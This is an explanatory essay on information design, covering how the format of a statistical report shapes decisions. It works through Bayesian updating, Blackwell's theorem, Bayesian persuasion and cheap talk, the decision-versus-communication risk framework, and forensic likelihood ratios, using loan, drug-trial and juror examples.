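# How the reporting of a statistical model's results shapes decisions: communication as information design

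## A report and the choice that follows from it

A statistical model's results usually affect the world through the choices of people who read them. A credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan. A judge reads a risk score before setting bail, and a regulator reads the results of a trial before licensing a drug. Each of these people receives a report, which may be a number, an interval, a category such as "high risk", a graph, a sentence or a recommendation. One model can produce many reports, and people who read different reports about the same case may well choose differently. Information design is the study of which way of reporting best serves a given aim when somebody else will act on the report. It draws on statistics for its theory of decisions under uncertainty, and on economics for its theory of how people with their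 own motives inform one another.

### The parts of a decision problem

The models in this literature share a few parts. The state is the unknown fact on which the outcome depends, such as whether an applicant will repay. A reporter (a person or a piece of software) turns data that bear on the state into a report by following a reporting rule, which assigns a report to everything the data might show. The decision-maker reads the report and chooses an action. A payoff function gives the gain or loss for each combination of action and state. Statisticians tend to use losses and economists payoffs, but a loss is just a payoff with the sign reversed.

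In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) illustrate the payoff function with an umbrella. Going without one in the rain means a loss of 100, carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 50, and the other two combinations involve no loss. If the chance of rain is r, the average loss is 100r without the umbrella and 50(1 − r) with it, so a person minimizing average loss takes it whenever r exceeds one third. Somebody who minds carrying it more has a higher threshold. A forecaster who says only "take an umbrella" chooses that threshold for the listener, when the forecaster's job is only to estimate the chance of rain.

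The decision-maker's prior belief is the probability they give to each state before reading the report, and their posterior belief is the probability they give it afterwards.

### Four groups of applicants

Suppose that loan applicants fall into four equally common groups, whose members repay with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The reporter can use the model to identify an applicant's group, but the lender cannot. The lender's prior probability that an applicant will repay is therefore the average of the four, 0.5. The reporter could give the lender the exact probability for every applicant, which is full disclosure, or coarsen it, for instance by stating only whether it is above or below 50%.

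What should the lender believe on reading "above 50%"? Bayes' rule gives the answer. Take the prior probability of the state, multiply it by the probability of getting this report if that state holds, and divide by the overall probability of getting this report. With 1,000 applicants, 250 from each group, the groups contain 50, 100, 150 and 200 people who will repay. That makes 500 repayers and 500 defaulters. Of the repayers, 350 belong to the two better groups and so carry the report "above 50%", a share of 0.7. Of the defaulters, 150 do, a share of 0.3. The posterior is

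(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7,

which is simply 350 repayers out of the 500 people with that report. After "below 50%" the same calculation gives 0.3.

The two reports are equally common, so their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, average to 0.5, the prior. The exact probabilities also average to 0.5. A reporting rule sorts the applicants into groups without changing who will repay, so the groups' repayment rates, weighted by size, must average to the overall rate. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this from the identity P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E), and illustrates a violation with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Those trials took both a prisoner's fear and her lack of fear as proof of guilt, but if fear raises the probability of guilt, its absence must lower it.

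The possible rise and fall in a hypothesis's probability need not be equal in size. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an analyst who wonders whether a process succeeds exactly half the time or at some other, unknown rate. After five successes in a row, the analyst gives the "other rate" hypothesis a probability of 0.84. A sixth success, which has a probability of about 0.80, would raise this to 0.90, while a failure, which has a probability of about 0.20, would lower it to 0.60. The rise and the fall cancel exactly when each is weighted by its probability.

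No reporting rule can make a decision-maker who reasons correctly more optimistic on average, because their posteriors must average to the prior. This is the only limit of its kind, since Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some reporting rule produces it.

### Two lenders

Lenders A and B both get 0 if they refuse an applicant. Lender A gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1 from a default. If an applicant repays with probability p, A expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from lending, so it lends when p exceeds 1/2. Lender B also gains 1 from a repaid loan but loses 2 from a default, perhaps because it recovers less of the money. B expects p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, so it lends only when p exceeds 2/3.

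When the report gives the exact probability, A lends to the two better groups and expects to gain 0.2 per applicant in one and 0.6 in the other, an average of (0.2 + 0.6)/4 = 0.2 over all four groups. B lends only to the best group and expects an average of 0.4/4 = 0.1. When the report gives only "above or below 50%", A lends to the same two groups, where the posterior is now 0.7 and the expected gain 0.4 per loan, and still averages 0.2 per applicant. B now lends to both groups too, because 0.7 is just over the two thirds B needs, but expects only 0.1 per loan, or 0.05 per applicant.

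| What the lender sees | Lender A, per applicant | Lender B, per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 0 |
| "Above or below 50%" | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| "Above or below 70%" | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Exact probability | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The same coarse report combines the 0.6 and 0.8 groups for both lenders. A would lend to both groups anyway, so A loses nothing. B would lend to only one of them but can no longer tell them apart, so B loses half of the profit. In general, coarsening a report makes a decision-maker worse off only when it combines cases that call for different actions.

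Moving the cut to 70% helps B and hurts A. "Above 70%" now picks out only the best group, which is what B needs, so B's payoff returns to 0.1. A reads "below 70%" as a posterior of 0.4 and refuses to lend, turning away the 0.6 group, on which A would have made money. A's payoff falls to 0.15, so the better cut depends on who is lending.

### Blackwell's comparison of reports

Neither lender does better with a coarse report than with the exact probability, and the statistician David Blackwell showed that this holds far more generally. He used "experiment" to mean any source of observations whose distribution depends on the state, so a reporting rule is an experiment. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) calls experiment A more informative than experiment B if, for any set of actions and losses, a decision-maker can attain with A every pattern of expected losses attainable with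 B.

The easy half of the theory is that a lender who has the exact probability can do everything a lender with a coarser report can, and more. The first lender can always replace the probability with "above 50%" and act on that. The same argument covers reports blurred by random error. In a numerical example from QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, one signal matches the state 80% of the time and another 60%. Reversing the better signal at random one time in three makes it match only 60% of the time, so anyone with the better signal can produce the worse one. Blackwell's followers call the degraded version a garbling. Starting from even odds, the better signal moves the posterior to 0.8 or 0.2, and the garbling moves it only to 0.6 or 0.4. More information pushes the posteriors further from the prior, though both pairs still average to 0.5.

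The converse is harder to prove. If every decision-maker who reasons correctly, whatever their prior and payoffs, does at least as well with one report as with another, then the second report must be a garbling of the first. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for problems with two states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending the result to experiments with finitely many outcomes, gives a new proof, and removes the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

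Ranking one report above another requires agreement among all possible decision-makers, which is a demanding condition. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) formally describes the resulting order as only partial, so many pairs of reports have no ranking. The 50% cut and the 70% cut are such a pair, since A does better with one and B with the other. Blackwell's theorem ranks full disclosure above both cuts but does not rank the cuts against each other, and a designer often has to choose between two such reports.

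### Decision-makers who do not reason correctly

The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker knows the reporting rule, applies Bayes' rule to the report, and takes the best action for the resulting posterior. If any of these assumptions fails, more detail can do harm.

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, works through two kinds of mistaken updating, and his numbers can be applied to loans. Suppose a lender gains 20 from repayment and loses 30 from default, and so should lend only if the probability of repayment is above 0.6. Before any report, that probability is 0.5. A report either shows that the borrower will certainly default or raises the probability of repayment to 0.5625. A lender who reasons correctly refuses in both cases and earns 0. A lender who overreacts and takes 0.5625 for 0.625 makes the loan and loses an average of 1.875 per loan, whereas with no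 report this lender would have refused and earned 0.

Under-response does subtler damage, because it can make a finer report less useful than a coarser one. Suppose the lender moves only half as far from the prior as Bayes' rule requires, and the report takes three equally likely values, with correct posteriors of 0, 0.625 and 0.875. The lender should make the loan after either of the upper two values, but treats 0.625 as 0.5625 and refuses, earning about 4.6 per applicant instead of 5. If the report merges the upper two values, their correct posterior is 0.75. The lender treats this as 0.625, which is high enough to lend, and earns the full 5. Whitmeyer notes from earlier work that a lender who under-responds in this way never does worse with a report than with none.

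His general theorem concerns people whose beliefs distort the correct posterior in the same way, whichever report led to it. Of these ways of updating, only Bayes' rule guarantees that more information never hurts and that it helps in at least one decision. Blackwell's theorem is therefore fragile, and a case for full disclosure also needs evidence about how people read reports.

Everyone in these examples understands the reporting rule, but people can also go wrong by misunderstanding it. The lender could get from "above 50%" to 0.7 only by knowing the four groups and the cutoff. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies software that picks out a few facts about a case to show a person. It finds that simple selection methods come close to the best possible when the person takes those facts at face value. When the person also asks why the software picked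 them, the best method is more complicated and may confuse people who don't ask.

Even a decision-maker who understands a report perfectly can do worse with more detail if they must follow a fixed rule. Suppose lender B's head office tells its branches to lend whenever the probability of repayment exceeds 50%. With the 70% cut, a branch sees posteriors of 0.4 and 0.8, lends only to the best group, and makes 0.1 per applicant. With the exact probability, it must also lend to the 0.6 group, at a loss, and its profit falls to 0.05. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) study the general problem in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, for regulators with a prescribed test or prediction software that nobody can retrain. For rules that depend only on the posterior, they prove that more informative data can never hurt if and only if the expected loss is a concave function of the posterior,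 which means that merging several posteriors into their average never lowers the loss. The branch's rule fails this condition because merging the 0.6 group with the two worse ones brings their average below 50%, which prevents the bad loans.

### What the reporter wants

Statistical decision theory began without a separate role for the person who reports results. In 1939 Abraham Wald published a general framework that treated estimation and hypothesis testing as cases of a single problem, choosing under uncertainty. The entry *Abraham Wald* (2008) in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences describes this as probably his most important contribution to statistics. In Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), the loss is what the statistician suffers by making a given decision when a given distribution is the true one, so the person who analyses the data also acts on them.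 Wald's rules go directly from data to decision. Manski (2019), in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, points out that such a rule need not draw any conclusion about the true state, but he defends going from data to inference to decision as a practical procedure. When one person makes the inference and another makes the decision, reporting becomes a separate problem, and the theory then depends on the reporter's goals.

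The mildest assumption is that the reporter shares the decision-maker's aims. If there is only one decision-maker, who reasons correctly, the report needs little design, because the reporter can show everything or just name the best action. Andrews and Shapiro (2022), in *A Model of Scientific Communication*, keep this assumption but consider an audience whose members have different priors or losses. These differences alone make it difficult to choose a report.

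A reporter may instead have aims that differ from the reader's and not be bound to a reporting rule once the data are in. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a reporter divides the range of possible findings into intervals and reveals only which interval the finding falls in. The reporter reveals more when the two parties' preferences are closer.

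In the remaining case, the reporter's aims differ from the decision-maker's, but the reporter is committed to an announced reporting rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume such a commitment in what they named Bayesian persuasion, a term still in use. Their reporter chooses freely what to investigate but cannot distort or hide the result. *Information Bargaining* (2025) explains that in cheap talk the decision-maker does not learn the reporting rule in advance, whereas in persuasion the reporter announces the rule first and then follows it. A credit bureau that publishes its cut-offs and cannot move them for a particular applicant is committed in this sense. A broker who earns a fee on every loan makes no such commitment when describing each applicant to the lender in whatever words seem likely to work.

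## Reporting to readers who disagree

The two lenders needed different cut-offs because their losses differed, but readers can also differ in their beliefs. One doctor reading a drug trial may have seen the drug work many times, while another has never trusted it. Andrews and Shapiro study this problem for a scientist who wants each reader to do as well as possible, judged by that reader's own beliefs.

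### Two ways to score a reporting rule

An analyst will see data X, whose distribution depends on an unknown truth θ, such as a drug's effect. Before seeing the data, the analyst announces a reporting rule c, and afterward reports c(X). Each reader a has a prior over θ, and E_a is an average using that reader's probabilities. L(d, θ) is the loss from decision d when the truth is θ. All readers share this loss function, but the setup still covers readers whose losses differ, because θ can be expanded to include those differences.

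Decision risk is the loss a reader expects if they must adopt whatever the analyst reports:

E_a[ L(c(X), θ) ]

Communication risk is the loss a reader expects if they update on the report and then choose for themselves:

E_a[ inf_d E_a[ L(d, θ) | c(X) ] ]

In the second formula, the inner average is the loss the reader expects from decision d after reading the report. inf_d is the smallest value of this loss over all decisions. The outer average is over all the reports the reader might have received. Communication risk never exceeds decision risk for the same rule, because a reader who is free to choose can always do what the analyst recommends.

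One rule dominates another if it gives no reader a higher risk and at least one reader a lower risk. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. The same mathematics describes a single reader who knows something the analyst doesn't. Each prior is then a belief this reader might hold, depending on what they know.

### A negative estimate of an effect that cannot be negative

Several governments must decide how heavily to subsidize deworming drugs for children. The ideal subsidy equals the drugs' true average effect on weight, and a government's loss is the squared difference between its subsidy and that ideal. Everyone accepts that the drugs cannot make children lighter on average. The analyst runs a randomized trial and subtracts the control group's average weight gain from the treated group's. Because of sampling error, the difference is negative. The analyst must decide whether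 to report that negative estimate or zero.

If the governments must adopt the printed number, printing zero is better than printing a negative estimate. A negative number would turn the subsidy into a tax, and because the effect is at least zero, zero is closer to it than any negative number is. Under decision risk, the rule "print zero in place of a negative estimate" therefore dominates the rule "print the estimate".

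If each government sets its own subsidy, the order reverses. No government would tax the drugs anyway, so reporting a negative estimate as zero protects nobody. It also hides useful information, because a very negative estimate is stronger evidence against a large benefit than a slightly negative one.

The loss can be calculated using a formula for the reader's posterior in Andrews and Shapiro's proof. For example, a government's prior might be a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 kg and the negative half cut off. Before the trial, the government then expects an effect of 0.80 kg. If the trial's estimate has a standard error of 1 kg, it will be negative a quarter of the time.

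| Trial's estimate | Government's best guess if the analyst prints the estimate | Best guess if the analyst prints zero |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 kg | 0.55 kg | 0.47 kg |
| −1 kg | 0.42 kg | 0.47 kg |
| −2 kg | 0.32 kg | 0.47 kg |

A printed zero stands for every estimate at or below zero, so the government can only respond with the average of what all those estimates imply. If it only had to decide whether to buy a programme whose cost is worth 0.45 kg, it would refuse after seeing an estimate of −1 or −2 but buy after seeing a printed zero.

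Averaging the squared error over everything the trial might have found gives both risks for this government.

| Reporting rule | Decision risk | Communication risk |
|---|---|---|
| Print the estimate | 1.00 | 0.260 |
| Print zero in place of a negative estimate | 0.68 | 0.261 |

The two criteria rank the rules in opposite order, but the gaps differ greatly in size. Dominance ignores the size of the gaps, which matters once some readers don't behave as the model requires.

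Andrews and Shapiro take a real example from a trial that Kruger and colleagues published in 1996. Among children who ate unfortified soup, the 15 who took deworming drugs gained 0.9 kg on average and the 14 who took a placebo gained 1.0 kg. Kruger and colleagues wrote that one could expect the drugs to help, and a later review by Croke and colleagues found no scientific reason to think the drugs reduce weight. Kruger and colleagues still reported the two averages unchanged. Four of the 22 estimates in Croke and colleagues' review are negative, and none of the four studies that produced them replaced its estimate with zero.

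Under communication risk, printing both averages is even better than printing the difference. A reader who feels certain how much untreated children gain will ignore the control group and use only the treated group's average, which can't be worked out from the difference alone. Four studies are weak evidence for a theory of what scientists do, though, and scientists who printed raw averages simply out of habit would have written the same papers.

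The conflict also arises when the sign of the effect is unknown. Suppose the trial runs at three or more sites and readers choose a subsidy for each. Statisticians have known since 1961 that the James–Stein estimator, which pulls all the site estimates towards zero, has a smaller total squared error than the raw estimates whatever the true effects are, so it dominates them under decision risk. But the version Andrews and Shapiro use turns a range of weak results into zeros, and readers cannot recover the data from those zeros, so the raw estimates dominate under communication risk.

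### When the trial is a tie

In the second example, doctors must choose among several treatments after a trial that gave each treatment to the same number of patients. Under both rules, the analyst recommends the treatment with the most successes. If all the treatments tie, one rule picks a treatment at random, and the other reports that the trial was inconclusive. Andrews and Shapiro treat "inconclusive" as a decision to prescribe nothing, which is worse than prescribing any of the treatments.

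Doctors who must follow the report therefore prefer that it break ties at random, while doctors who choose for themselves prefer that it disclose the tie. Under the random rule, a doctor who reads "drug B" cannot tell whether B did better or was picked by coin toss.

Suppose a trial gives each of two drugs to one patient. A doctor thinks it 60% likely that drug A cures 75% of patients and drug B 25%, and 40% likely that the figures are the other way round. The trial ties 37.5% of the time, with both patients cured or neither. If the analyst recommends a drug at random after a tie, without reporting the tie, the doctor can do no better than follow the recommendation, and prescribes the better drug 75% of the time. If the analyst reports ties, the doctor chooses drug A after each one and prescribes the better drug 79% of the time. A doctor who had to obey the report would still be right 75%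 of the time if the analyst broke ties at random, but would leave patients untreated after every tie if the analyst reported them.

Andrews and Shapiro prove that no rule in this setting is admissible under both criteria. A rule that sometimes reports "inconclusive" sometimes makes an obedient doctor prescribe nothing, so another rule dominates it under decision risk. A rule that never reports "inconclusive" leaves one of the few available reports unused. Because the data can come out in many more ways than there are reports, the unused report could have marked a distinction useful to some doctor, so another rule dominates this one under the other criterion. A 2020 version of the paper gives two general conditions for the result. Some decision must be worse than another whatever the truth, and there must be fewer possible decisions than distinct patterns of best choices across readers that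 the data could produce.

UpToDate, a publisher that condenses medical research into advice for doctors, provides an example from practice. Its article on choosing among a common class of antidepressants reports no clear winner. Instead of naming a drug at random, it advises doctors to go by other factors, such as what the patient prefers. It also goes through the trials before reaching this conclusion, which gives readers more information than the word "inconclusive" alone.

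### When the two criteria agree

With a single reader, or readers who all think alike, the conflict disappears, since the analyst can just name their best decision.

It also disappears, in a weaker sense, if the analyst judges each rule by its highest risk for any reader. A rule that minimizes this worst-case risk is called minimax. Andrews and Shapiro prove that, under some technical conditions, a rule that is minimax in decision risk is also minimax in communication risk if the set of priors is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two readers' priors is also some reader's prior. With a convex set, there is a reader, or a series of readers, for whom even a rule designed for them alone would have a risk as high as the minimax rule's worst. Letting those readers choose their own decisions doesn't reduce their risk, so no other report can lower the worst case.

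Convexity matters because it guarantees that some readers will be unsure which way a survey is biased, and the worst case concerns those readers. Suppose a survey gives an estimate of 20. One reader is certain that surveys like this run 5 too high, and another is certain that they run 5 too low. They correct the figure to 15 and 25 respectively, and both find the survey useful. An analyst who had to settle on one number for both readers would trust the survey less, and would ignore it altogether if there were no limit to the bias that a reader might believe in. A third reader, who thinks the two biases equally likely, cannot correct the figure and must treat the bias as noise, as the analyst would.

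The agreement is limited. With two treatments, picking one at random after a tie is minimax for doctors who must follow the report, and therefore also for doctors who choose for themselves. For doctors who choose, reporting the tie still dominates picking at random, but an analyst who cares only about the worst case has no reason to prefer it.

### What the model asks of readers

Andrews and Shapiro offer the model as a description of some scientific reporting and take no position on which principle scientists should follow. Anyone who wants advice from it has to examine its assumptions that readers know the reporting rule, update their beliefs correctly and read without effort.

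Suppose first that the government in the deworming example does not know that the analyst replaces negative estimates with zero. It takes a printed zero for a real estimate of zero and guesses 0.56 kg, whereas a reader who knew the rule would guess 0.47 kg. The average extra loss from printing zero roughly triples, from 0.0011 to 0.0035, which strengthens the case for printing the estimate.

The answer changes completely if some readers simply copy the printed number. These are the obedient readers of the decision criterion, and printing zero lowers their average loss by 0.32, almost 300 times the amount it adds for a reader who updates. Even if only one reader in a hundred copies the number, printing zero gives the lower average loss over the whole readership. It is odd for a theory of communication to leave out so large a benefit, and it does so only because it includes no such readers.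 An analyst can avoid the choice by printing the estimate with a sentence explaining why a negative value should be read as little or no effect.

Under the third assumption, the analyst has no reason to be brief. In the model, coarsening a report never helps a reader, for the reason Blackwell gave, so the analyst should report enough to replace the data. If readers disagree in enough ways, only the full data are enough. Andrews and Shapiro show that a short summary can be nearly as useful as the data when the disagreements it ignores are small, and they recommend one when the data are confidential or too bulky to publish. But they treat these as limits on the analyst, and the model leaves out limits on the reader's time, such as a doctor having only ten minutes between patients.

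### Decisions that bind everyone

Some real settings fit the decision criterion better. Andrews and Shapiro mention a government committee that decides which treatment to reimburse for all practitioners, and a scientific committee that decides where to point a telescope whose data many researchers will use. In both cases, one choice applies to people who disagree, and those people can't correct it afterward.

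Economists who recommend policies usually use this criterion too. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews an approach that Charles Manski began in 2004. It scores procedures for collecting data and turning them into a recommendation by their expected regret, which is the welfare lost by adopting the recommended policy instead of the best one. Most researchers who take this approach look for procedures whose regret stays low in the worst state of the world. The approach is relevant to many papers, since Opocher counts at least one policy recommendation in 321 of 471 empirical articles published in American Economic Association journals between 2015 and 2025.

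The minimax-regret rule can also call for a random choice. Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that, for two treatments and yes-or-no outcomes, the rule is to toss a coin when the evidence is exactly balanced. If people also differ in a continuous characteristic, such as age, and the treatment's effect may vary with it in any way at all, the rule is to toss a coin for everybody, regardless of the data. Opocher observes that such rules are very rarely used, since it is hard to imagine a policymaker assigning a policy by lot. Ordinary policymakers, like UpToDate's doctors, seem to want to know that the evidence is balanced and then decide on other grounds.

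The review also shows that a coarse report can build in a value judgment its readers may not share. Aleksey Tetenov worked out how a policymaker must weigh two kinds of regret for the usual significance test to be the right rule for adopting a new policy. In his model, a test at the 5% level suits a policymaker who weighs the regret from adopting a worse policy about 102 times as heavily as the regret from missing a better one. At the 1% level, the ratio is about 970. Few policymakers would choose these weights, but they can't apply their own if the report gives only "significant" or "not significant".

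Opocher proposes that, once the data are in, researchers present the rival recommendations side by side in a table. The example uses a trial in which Hussam and colleagues gave cash grants of 6,000 rupees to owners of small businesses in an Indian city. Opocher used part of the data to find a targeting rule, which gives grants to owners who are at least 30 and whose peers rank them in roughly the top 30%. In the rest of the data, estimated average profits are 4,197 rupees with no grants, 5,218 with targeting and 5,490 with grants for all, and targeting costs a quarter as much as grants for all. The last two profit figures differ by 271 rupees, with a standard error of 493. The table is for a policymaker who may value public money differently from the researcher, since one who was certain to follow the recommendation would need to know only which option was best. In practice, therefore, the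 approach moves towards the communication criterion, even though its theory does not.

### Choosing an experiment for an unknown audience

Disagreement among readers also affects which data are worth collecting. *Learning What to Learn* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2025) starts from the fact that an experiment seldom answers the whole policy question. To predict how a cash-transfer programme would affect school attendance across rural Kenya, researchers might run a small trial there and take the remaining quantities from an earlier study of Mexico's Progresa programme. Readers will disagree about how far to trust the Mexican figures, and the researchers do not know what those readers believe.

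Readers who trust the borrowed figures want the experiment that removes the most statistical noise, while sceptical readers want the one that replaces the borrowed figures that most affect the answer. If researchers planned for the worst case across all degrees of scepticism, the most sceptical readers would determine the design. Epanomeritakis and Viviano instead compare each design's loss with the loss of the design researchers would choose if they knew how sceptical their readers were. They then choose a design for which the ratio of the two losses is never very large, whatever the degree of scepticism.

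Their theorem fits with the minimax result above. For a given degree of scepticism, the worst-off reader does exactly as well when free to update in any way as under the best fixed formula for combining the two kinds of evidence. This holds for a class of priors that limits the size of the bias readers expect but not its direction. The class is convex, so it includes the priors of readers who cannot tell which way to correct the Mexican figures.

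### The expert and the juror

Forensic experts face the same problem when they report to a judge or jury. Many report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the prosecution's account is true, divided by its probability if the defence's account is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to give the posterior odds, so prior odds of 0.1 and a ratio of 100 give posterior odds of 10 to 1. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which the expert supplies the ratio and jurors multiply their own prior odds by it. According to *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting*, a statement by the board of a European professional society, the international standard ISO 21043 presents the likelihood-ratio framework as the logically correct method.

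The standard practice of reporting a likelihood ratio lets jurors keep their own prior but expects them to adopt the expert's likelihoods. The ratio is all a juror needs if the juror and the expert agree on how probable the evidence is under each account. In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), Lund and Iyer argue that a court can't assume this agreement. The expert reached the ratio by choosing one statistical model among many that fit the data, and a juror has no obligation to share that choice. Lund and Iyer first made this argument in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), where they held that Bayesian decision theory covers a person's own decisions, not the transfer of information from an expert to someone else.

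Lund and Iyer want jurors to treat the expert's statement as a new piece of evidence and ask how often this expert would make it under each account. Suppose an expert reports that glass on a suspect's clothes is "identified" as coming from a broken window. A juror who knows only that this expert says so more often when it is true than when it is false might consider every pair of frequencies that fits this description equally likely. On average, the juror would then expect the statement two thirds of the time if the glass came from the window and one third of the time if it didn't, which gives the statement a likelihood ratio of only 2.

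Suppose the expert also presents results from tests on samples of known origin, in which "identified" was reported for 95% of true matches and 5% of non-matches. After 20 tests of each kind, the expert's statement multiplies this juror's odds of a match by about 10, and after 100 by about 16. The multiplier approaches 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05) as the tests accumulate. For a juror who began at even odds, the statement raises the probability of a match to 67% without the test results and to nearly 95% with a great many of them.

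The same argument applies to an expert who reports a number. In another of Lund and Iyer's calculations, a juror with only vague expectations about an expert's method learns little from even an extreme ratio until they see the test results. If two experts give different ratios for the same evidence, the juror's answer also depends on which ratio they multiply by. Lund and Iyer (2024) add in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* that telling a court that somebody has "validated" a method is not enough, because the juror needs to know how many tests there were, under what conditions, and with what results.

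The main objection is that a juror who follows this advice may focus on the expert and forget the evidence. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* calls this feature agnosticism. If the juror considers only how often an expert's identifications are right, it no longer matters whether the DNA profile in this case is common or extremely rare. The objection is fair when the expert gives a one-word conclusion, which leaves out detail about the evidence before the juror hears it. It is weaker when the expert reports a ratio together with the ratios the same method gave in tests, because a rare profile still produces a larger number.

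Lund and Iyer concede that hardly any juror will do such a calculation, so their proposal also depends on how real readers use a report. The evidence on this is mixed. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, describes an experiment by Bali and Martire in which lay people read a whole expert report and judged the evidence much the same whether the report's conclusion was a ratio, a phrase or a category. Earlier studies, several of which used only excerpts, had found that the format mattered. The claim that courts need the test results has better support. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* measured likelihood ratios for face comparisons and found them modest compared with the phrases experts use to describe them. A juror who adopted the expert's phrase would have given the evidence too much weight, and could not have discovered this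 without the measurements.

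## Reporters who want a particular decision

Andrews and Shapiro's analyst wants every reader to do well. Many reporters instead want a particular decision. A drug company wants a regulator to approve its drug, and a broker who earns a fee on each loan wants the lender to lend. These reporters can influence the decision without lying, because they choose which cases get the same report.

### The broker's best rule

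Suppose a broker reports to lender B on the four groups of loan applicants, whose repayment probabilities run from 0.2 to 0.8. B lends when the probability is at least 2/3. (B is indifferent at exactly 2/3, and the theory assumes that it lends.) The broker earns the same fee on every loan and commits to a reporting rule that B knows.

If the broker discloses the exact probabilities, B lends only to the best group, a quarter of all applicants. To do better, the broker needs only two reports, "approve" and "refuse". Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a committed reporter can do as well with recommendations that the reader always follows as with any other kind of report. B will follow "approve" as long as the loans with that report don't lose money on average.

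Suppose there are 1,600 applicants, 400 from each group. B's expected gain from a loan, 3p − 2, is 0.4 for the best group, −0.2 for the next, then −0.8 and −1.4. The 400 best applicants bring B an expected gain of 160. Adding all 400 applicants from the 0.6 group reduces this to 80, which offsets the expected loss on 100 applicants from the 0.4 group, at 0.8 each. The broker picks these 100 at random. Because the broker adds applicants in order of B's expected loss, smallest first, no other selection could include more applicants without leaving B with an expected loss overall.

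The report "approve" now goes to 900 of the 1,600 applicants, or 56.25%. Of these 900, an expected 600 will repay, so their posterior probability of repaying is exactly 2/3.

| Reporting rule | Applicants who get a loan | Lender B's gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 0 |
| Exact probability | 25% | 0.10 |
| "Above or below 50%" | 50% | 0.05 |
| The broker's best rule | 56.25% | 0 |

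B does no better than it would with no report. It makes no mistake, though, since refusing these applicants would also earn it 0. Knowing what the broker wants doesn't help B, because the reports are accurate and B has no other source of information.

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the idea with a prosecutor and a judge. Of all defendants, 30% are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best investigation implicates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty.

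### The general method

Let v(μ) be the reporter's expected payoff when the decision-maker's posterior is μ. The prosecutor's v is 0 for any probability of guilt below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. Since the posteriors must average to the prior μ₀, the reporter's problem is to

maximize E[v(μ)] subject to E[μ] = μ₀.

A rule with two reports corresponds to two points on the graph of v, joined by a straight line. The line's height at the prior is the rule's expected payoff. The concave envelope is the lowest concave curve that never falls below v, and its height at the prior is the best attainable payoff. Economists call this method concavification. For the prosecutor, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5 and then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, which is the 60% conviction rate, and the ends of the sloping line give the two posteriors, 0 and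 0.5.

The shape of v also determines how much a reporter should reveal: everything if v is convex, and nothing if it is concave. For example, the broker should tell lender A nothing. A lends at any probability of at least 1/2, so it already lends to everyone without a report. It then earns 0 per applicant, whereas it would earn 0.2 if it knew the exact probabilities. A's preferences are closer to the broker's than B's are, yet A gets less information. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this can happen when the reporter is committed, in contrast to cheap talk.

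The envelope for the broker's own problem must be drawn over B's full beliefs, which here consist of four probabilities, one for each group. Although B's decision depends only on the average probability of repayment, an envelope over that average gives only an upper bound. The line from 0.2, the worst group's probability, to 2/3 has a height of 64% at the prior of 0.5. No rule attains this, because all the refused applicants, 36% of the total, would have to come from the worst group, which contains only 25%.

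A short argument confirms the height of the correct envelope. If each applicant in the best group gets 1.5 points, each in the 0.6 group gets 0.75, and everybody else gets none, then an applicant's points are never fewer than 1 + 3.75(p − 2/3). Any set of applicants whose average p is at least 2/3 therefore averages at least one point each. All applicants average 0.5625 points, so no rule can get B to lend to more than 56.25% of them.

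### Without commitment

The broker's rule requires "refuse" for three quarters of the 0.4 group. For each of these applicants, the broker would earn a fee by reporting "approve" instead. If nothing prevents this, the broker reports "approve" for everyone, so B learns nothing and refuses everyone, and the broker earns nothing. Commitment to the rule therefore benefits the broker greatly but leaves B no better off.

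Cheap talk can still convey some information when the two parties' interests overlap. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the reporter knows the state exactly and the decision-maker picks a point on a scale. Suppose a developer can tell from its software exactly how much supervision a defendant needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The judge prefers 0.1 more supervision than the developer does, and each party's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, so both dislike large misses much more than small ones.

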